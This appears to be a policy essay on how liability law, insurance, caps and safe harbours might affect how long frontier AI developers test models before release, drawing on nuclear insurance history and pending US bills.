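Insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. An insurer can sell limited cover for small risks and learn from claims whether the price was right, but it can't do that with a catastrophe that might bankrupt it. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks seems to have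 made them more careful.

Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their customers own, do better than those owned by investors. An insurer with no competitors may also invest more in prevention, because customers can't take the benefits to a cheaper rival.

The liability rule also affects how insurers reduce claims. An insurer can prevent accidents or help its customers avoid blame, for instance by having lawyers keep damaging information out of sight. Clear and strict liability makes avoiding blame less useful. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might oppose better safety practices, because they would raise the standard that courts expect of all its customers.

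Trout concludes that insurance could help a lot with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but probably won't without government action. In Trout's view, developers are careless mainly because they are racing for customers, their founders are overconfident, and one developer's accident would damage every developer's reputation. Trout gives less weight to developers' inability to pay damages, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

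That conclusion depends on the size of the accident. Trout considers a $20 billion liability because that is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies could clearly pay that much, but few could pay for $1 trillion of harm, so inability to pay matters much more at that scale.

Trout recommends making a few leading developers insure against named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Under the proposal, developers couldn't use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

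In the trillion-dollar example, the price of that policy would hardly affect the launch date. With a 1% chance of an accident, a fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $20 million. A month of testing would reduce the premium by at most $5 million and cost the developer $500 million in lost profit. To delay the launch, the insurer would have to refuse cover until the developer had run its tests.

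If the law required developers to carry insurance that nobody sold, they couldn't legally release their models. In 1976, manufacturers held back the swine flu vaccine while they looked for insurance, although no law required them to have any. Trout proposes to avoid a similar halt by encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, and by threatening to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

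### A mutual insurer owned by developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) develop the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's accidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are too slow, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft, without experts finding out what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist founded the insurer where Trout works, so they have a commercial interest in a larger role for insurance.

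A mutual gives developers a reason to inspect each other's risky models before release. If five members share a $2 billion loss equally, the member that caused it pays $400 million and the other four together pay $1.6 billion. But because the member launching the model bears only a fifth of the insured loss, it would be less careful than if it paid alone, unless the mutual inspected its models or based its premium on its own risk.

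The members are also competitors. They could use safety standards to hold back a new company, or agree on lenient standards so that none of them has to delay a release. Delaying releases together could also lead to an antitrust suit, although Trout thinks a legal requirement to insure could protect cooperation on safety from such claims.

The American nuclear industry offers some support for the idea. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators created an institute that inspects plants and reports on how well they are run. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires them to belong to the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. However, frontier AI has no equivalent of the federal regulator that, as Trout notes, backed this arrangement with the power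 to revoke licences.

### Government support for insurers

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to have the most severe AI risks priced, just as it already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would cost little and could let insurers price some dangers they haven't considered, but it wouldn't by itself create any cover.

Governments can also pay for losses that private insurers can't. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes how states sometimes act as the reinsurer of last resort, covering insurers' losses above a ceiling. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do this for AI, which doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does.

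The effect of government cover on launches depends on whether the government charges for it. After September 11, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks without charging a premium in advance. Free cover of this kind would remove one reason for AI developers to delay a launch. Trout has proposed that the government instead charge developers premiums based on risk, including the risk of disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. This would work like a tax on dangerous launches, provided officials could estimate the danger.

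Allen wants government action for a different reason, to make insurance speed up AI adoption. Customers buy more readily once someone has checked the product and will pay if it fails, so insurance can speed up adoption even if it delays particular models.

### How the nuclear scheme works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a liability cap. The sums below apply to large commercial reactors.

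| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | First $500 million |
| Shared payments after an accident | The operators of all reactors, including the one at fault | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% if needed for claims and legal costs |
| Above the cap | Nobody is legally liable; Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed sum |

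With about 95 reactors, the first two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators promise to pay the second layer if an accident happens, instead of keeping it in a fund. Their payments are capped at about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full amount would take about seven years to collect.

In 1957, under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each nuclear plant and the government added $500 million. Liability was capped at the sum of the two. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from plant operators, and in 2024 Congress extended the act until the end of 2065.

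Victims of a serious release of radiation don't have to prove negligence, and the insurance also covers reactor makers and other suppliers. Like the vaccine compensation scheme, the act makes compensation easier to collect but limits the amount.

The shared payments spread the cost so widely that the operator at fault pays very little of it. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm outside the plant. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, and operators share the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. If the operator at fault has one reactor, it pays 1% of the harm, the same as every other operator with one reactor.

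### How large is the subsidy?

The cap is worth what operators would otherwise have to pay to cover harm above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this value at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules of the time, using insurance premiums to infer the risk of large accidents. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

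The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest, even though engineers had studied reactor accidents for decades. Estimates of what a cap would be worth to an AI developer would surely vary more.

### Did the cap create the industry or weaken safety?

Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act say nobody would have built commercial reactors without it. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage, more than 100 times the insurance on offer, and reactor makers said they wouldn't go ahead without protection from liability. When the Supreme Court upheld the act's liability cap in 1978, it accepted a lower court's finding that Duke Power probably couldn't have completed and operated two of its plants without the act.

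The Budget Office's estimate is consistent with this. General Electric and Westinghouse had large businesses outside nuclear power, and might have refused to accept even a tiny chance of losing them, as DuPont later did with implant materials. But the act also provided government money, which may have reassured companies more than the cap did. Japan never capped its operators' liability and still built more than 50 reactors, although its law protected reactor makers and allowed the government to help operators pay.

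Critics say that the liability cap makes nuclear operators less careful. No study isolates its effect, and operators had other strong incentives to avoid accidents. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. An operator that could lose its own plant has a good reason to prevent a meltdown, even if its liability to neighbours is capped. AI developers have less of this incentive, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid doesn't destroy the developer's data centres.

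Unlimited liability didn't prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The plant's owner, Tepco, owed compensation without a cap but couldn't pay it. The bill has passed 10 trillion yen, and the government had to provide the money and take control of the company. Tepco's assets limited how much it could pay, which had much the same effect as a cap.

The shared payments didn't make operators police each other either. Trout points out that American operators had been liable for them since the 1975 reform, but set up their inspection institute and mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. The prospect of paying after a disaster seems to have been too remote to change their behaviour.

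### How caps change the delay

The trillion-dollar example, with its 1% risk and delay cost of $500 million a month, shows how a cap would affect an AI launch. The developer's choice depends on the most it could have to pay, which is the smaller of the cap and its assets, plus any insurance priced according to the risk.

| Developer's resources | Liability cap | Most it could have to pay | Months of testing |
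|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | None | $50 billion | 0 |
| $50 billion, plus $200 billion of risk-priced insurance | None | $250 billion | 0.9 |
| $500 billion | None | $500 billion | 3.7 |
| $500 billion | $750 billion | $500 billion | 3.7 |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion | 0.9 |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | None | $1 trillion | 6.4 |

Raising the amount available to pay damages from $50 billion to $250 billion delays the launch by less than a month, because testing isn't worth its cost until the developer has more than $200 billion at stake. The $200 billion of insurance also does not exist, and it would be ten times Trout's limit for a single company. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to cover every kind of loss.

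A cap above the developer's assets doesn't change how careful the developer is, because it could never have paid that much. A cap below them shortens the delay and can lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have dropped. For a developer with $500 billion in assets and no cap, even the best schedule costs $3.8 billion in lost profit and expected damages, so it would abandon a model that earns $2 billion. With a $100 billion cap, it would launch the same model immediately and expect to pay $1 billion in damages. A cap the size of the nuclear one would lead every developer in the table to launch immediately.

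Pooling money in a shared fund doesn't by itself give a developer more reason to test. If five developers each promised $50 billion after an accident, victims could collect $250 billion, but the developer at fault would still pay only $50 billion and wouldn't test. Its four rivals would together expect to lose $2 billion from the untested launch. The fund would produce the 0.9-month delay only if the rivals could make the developer take account of their losses, for example by controlling when it launched.

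A cap could lengthen the delay if developers had to complete a set period of testing to qualify for it. Suppose the law offered the $100 billion cap only after 6.4 months of testing. This would be a kind of safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from some lawsuits if they meet stated conditions. The developer with $500 billion would lose $3.2 billion of profit and expect to pay $200 million in damages. The total, $3.4 billion, is less than the $3.8 billion it expects to lose without the cap, so it would test for 6.4 months instead of 3.7. The developer with $50 billion would gain nothing from a $100 billion cap and would still launch immediately.

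## What executives, legal scholars and policymakers expect

Most people who argue about AI liability expect it to delay releases, but they disagree about whether that is good. Their shared expectation is weak evidence, because campaigners for stricter law want to believe that liability restrains developers, and opponents want to show that it does damage. Executives know the most about launch decisions, but they also have an interest in the answer.

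### Two surveys of executives

In the late 1980s the Conference Board, a business research organisation, published two surveys on product liability that reached opposite conclusions. For the 1987 survey, Nathan Weber questioned risk managers, who buy insurance and handle claims, at 232 large American companies. About two-thirds said liability added 1% or less to their products' prices. Many also reported safer products and clearer instructions. According to a National Academies volume, the risk managers thought liability had a "relatively insignificant impact" on American business.

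McGuire (1988) surveyed chief executives for *The impact of product liability*. More than 500 took part, from large and small companies, according to a Lumen Learning textbook. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports that 40% said liability had a major impact on their companies and 20% a minimal one. One-third of the companies had cancelled a new product because of liability risks, or nearly 40% according to other accounts of the survey. About a third said they had made products safer, and almost half had improved their warnings.

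Both groups may have accurately described what they saw. Risk managers see premiums and claims, and a product that never launches produces neither. Liability could therefore cost little on average and still stop some launches.

Even so, the chief executives probably overstated the burden. American business was campaigning for weaker product liability law at the time, and the survey report called for reform. Blaming lawyers for a cancelled product is also more comfortable than blaming weak demand or poor design. The survey also counted companies rather than products, so if each company had considered 50 new products and a third had cancelled one, liability would have stopped fewer than 1% of the products. Studies of companies' behaviour give a more mixed picture than the executives' answers. Viscusi and Moore found more research at firms with average liability costs, while Galasso and Luo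 found about 40% fewer device applications during mass litigation.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some qualifications, as the main basis of tort law for foundation models, the general-purpose models that most AI products run on. This is partly because negligence takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

The model in the earlier example would earn $4 million but cause $5 million of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability. If the model also brought other people $10 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, strict liability would cost society a net gain of $9 million.

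Supporters of strict liability can reply that this leaves victims to bear losses so that everyone else can benefit, and that the government could subsidise those benefits directly. If the model brought no benefits to others, a negligence rule would allow a release that left society worse off, unless a court found the release itself negligent.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects developers' incentives to keep records. A developer can win a negligence case by showing that it tested carefully. That evidence doesn't help under strict liability, where care is no defence, and a log that connects the model to the injury can cause the developer to lose.

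The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, argues that victims may be unable to prove negligence because the evidence about design, training and safety is inside a few companies. It wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove, so the law should treat it like other unusually dangerous activities.

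Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence to address the problem of proof. If a model did something that closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, a customer whose AI agent emptied a bank account wouldn't need the developer's test reports. Ramakrishnan would also let some victims recover for financial and emotional losses, which negligence law now mostly excludes.

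Together, these changes would bring negligence close to strict liability for rogue agents. A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful, so testing before launch would remain useful in court. Because liability can still discourage developers from looking for dangers, Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation that has government or neutral experts check that developers are looking for them.

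### A safe harbour for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to relying on the courts while AI is changing quickly. Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, often years later, and until then developers have to guess what a court will accept. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, it would cost about a thousandth as much by the end of a three-year lawsuit, and far more people could misuse it.

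Defenders of tort law can reply that a lawsuit can affect companies as soon as it is filed, because their lawyers read the complaint. Companies that don't know how much testing a court will expect may also do extra to be safe. And a jury can consider a danger that nobody thought to include in a safety standard.

Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Developers would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection statutes. The certifier would examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal use of models, because individual models change too often to certify separately.

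Certification could delay some launches and speed up others. Suppose it takes two months. A developer that had planned one month of testing would launch a month later if avoiding misuse claims was worth more to it than a month's lost profit. A developer that had planned four months because it feared those claims might launch two months earlier.

The certification proposal only works if developers would otherwise risk being held liable for misuse. If courts hold only the criminals responsible, certification's protection from misuse claims is worth very little, and few developers will delay a launch to get certified.

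The certifiers might also be too lenient, since they would compete for developers' business. A company could shop around for the quickest approval, much as sellers of mortgage securities once shopped for credit ratings. To guard against this, Ball would have the government oversee the certifiers, and he argues that competition would also let certifiers show that different approaches work. Competition could speed up the checks while making them either better or worse, and which happens depends heavily on how willing officials are to withdraw a certifier's authority.

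Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of private governance, and later advised the Trump White House on AI. Fathom supported a California bill, SB 813, that as introduced in 2025 offered certified developers a defence in injury suits. Ball's separate draft federal statute would set uniform national rules for developers but leave in place state common law, which includes most tort law.

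### The Trump administration's position

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Bessent has refused to give developers a "liability shield" and said that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

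Bessent expects developers that must pay for harm to choose a sensible pace themselves. The position is also politically useful because it lets the administration reject new regulation and still blame the companies for an accident. President Trump has gone further, saying that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*).

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The objection is strong while American law remains so unsettled. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to delay a release, regardless of what the Treasury Secretary says. The White House's own proposal to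 limit state liability for misuse would further weaken the deterrent.

An administration that rejects a liability shield might still grant developers an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley complained in September that AI executives wanted one. An exemption could make it less risky for developers to delay releases together, but it wouldn't protect them from lawsuits by people their models injured.

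### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both more liability and less. Congress had passed none of these measures by mid-October 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Protect developers when professionals use their tools | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Apply product liability to AI systems | Introduced in September 2025 |
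| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Impose a duty of care and override some state AI rules | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care, let officials block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Make developers and users liable for hacking by AI agents | Introduced in October 2026 |
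| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act want slower launches. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary says the bill would stop companies from treating safety as secondary to deploying products "as quickly as possible". According to Drug and Device Law (2025), a law blog focused on the defence of drug and device makers, the bill would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. The blog also notes that the bill's findings rely on chatbot litigation in which no court had yet held a developer liable.

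Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Its effect on testing would depend on the standard of fault. Before introducing it, Hawley spoke of liability for reckless design (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so a developer could reduce its exposure by not testing for the danger. A duty to set reasonable limits would give it more reason to test.

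Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also urged senators to adopt strict liability. Ohm thinks the common law can adapt to AI, but warns that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent.

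The Senate negotiators' draft includes a duty of care. It would also let federal officials block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Like a court order, such a demand could delay a model's release before it harmed anyone. But if the draft's override of state AI laws extended to tort claims, developers might gain protection from lawsuits in exchange for federal supervision.

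Senator Cynthia Lummis expects liability to hold back useful products, and PYMNTS quotes her as saying that current rules "create barriers to innovation". Her RISE Act would protect a developer from claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its tool. The Senate text would still allow state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. Professionals who remained liable would still want accurate tools, so the bill would leave some incentive for safety, but it would not help the victims of a hacker.

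Several Republican senators worry about losing a race with China. Joni Ernst told the Senate hearing that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. This argument is stronger against rules that bind only American developers than against liability that courts could also enforce against Chinese companies with American assets.

### What the companies support

Companies' positions on particular bills are more informative than their general support for safety. OpenAI declined an invitation for its chief executive to testify at Hawley's hearing, but told Roll Call that it wanted to work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It didn't say whether that legislation should include liability. AI executives also signed a White House commitment in September that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called the commitment "morally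 binding", but a moral obligation gives an injured person no obvious claim in court.

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the catastrophes intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's support suggests that it expected liability for catastrophes to cost it something, since a company gains little from protection against claims it thinks it would always win. We can't tell from this whether that expected cost was delaying any of its models. Anthropic may have opposed the protection on principle, because its customers value a reputation for safety, or for both reasons.

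### Effects on open-weight models

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. If releasing a model for free would earn its developer $20 million in indirect business but expose it to $50 million in expected damages, the developer would keep the weights private, even if the release would give the public $100 million in benefits.

Some people would welcome this effect. OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, although OpenAI would gain customers if its rivals stopped giving models away. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the additional risks, but thought this could change.

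The details of the law matter a great deal. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat frontier developers as manufacturers, except where a third party had substantially altered the AI model. That exception might protect a company if someone retrained its weights to remove the safeguards. Ball's safe harbour could be less useful to such a company, because a certifier might require it to monitor how its model is used, which it often can't do.

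### Effects on customers and smaller rivals

Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI developers into their customers' markets. Suppose a start-up sells an AI medical assistant that earns $10 million a year before paying for the model or any injuries. The start-up pays the developer $2 million for the model and expects to pay $3 million in damages. If a new law makes the developer pay the damages instead, the developer can raise its fee to $5 million, as in Tsoy's model, and both companies earn what they did before.

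But the start-up now has less reason to be careful. If the developer can't monitor it and expected damages rise to $6 million, a $5 million fee no longer covers them. The developer might earn more by building its own medical assistant, keeping the damages at $3 million and earning $7 million. It could then launch its own product on schedule while delaying or denying other companies' access. This is less likely if the start-up has medical expertise that the developer lacks, or if the developer can require the start-up to pay part of any damages.

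The Future of Life Institute says that under current law, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. A law that held developers liable could make it easier for those companies to launch products.

Critics of liability often predict that it will favour wealthy companies, and the fixed costs of legal work do favour them. Spending $20 million on compliance uses 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million. A small company may also need a wealthy partner, and under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, victims could collect both companies' shares of the damages from the partner alone. That would give the partner a reason to choose established customers, or to demand insurance before supplying a start-up.

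Damages can deter a judgment-proof start-up less than a rich company, because the start-up has less to lose. Without an insurance requirement, stricter liability could slow the rich company and leave the start-up almost unaffected. If the law required both to buy full insurance, they would pay the same fair premium for the same risk, and the start-up would be more likely to abandon the launch.
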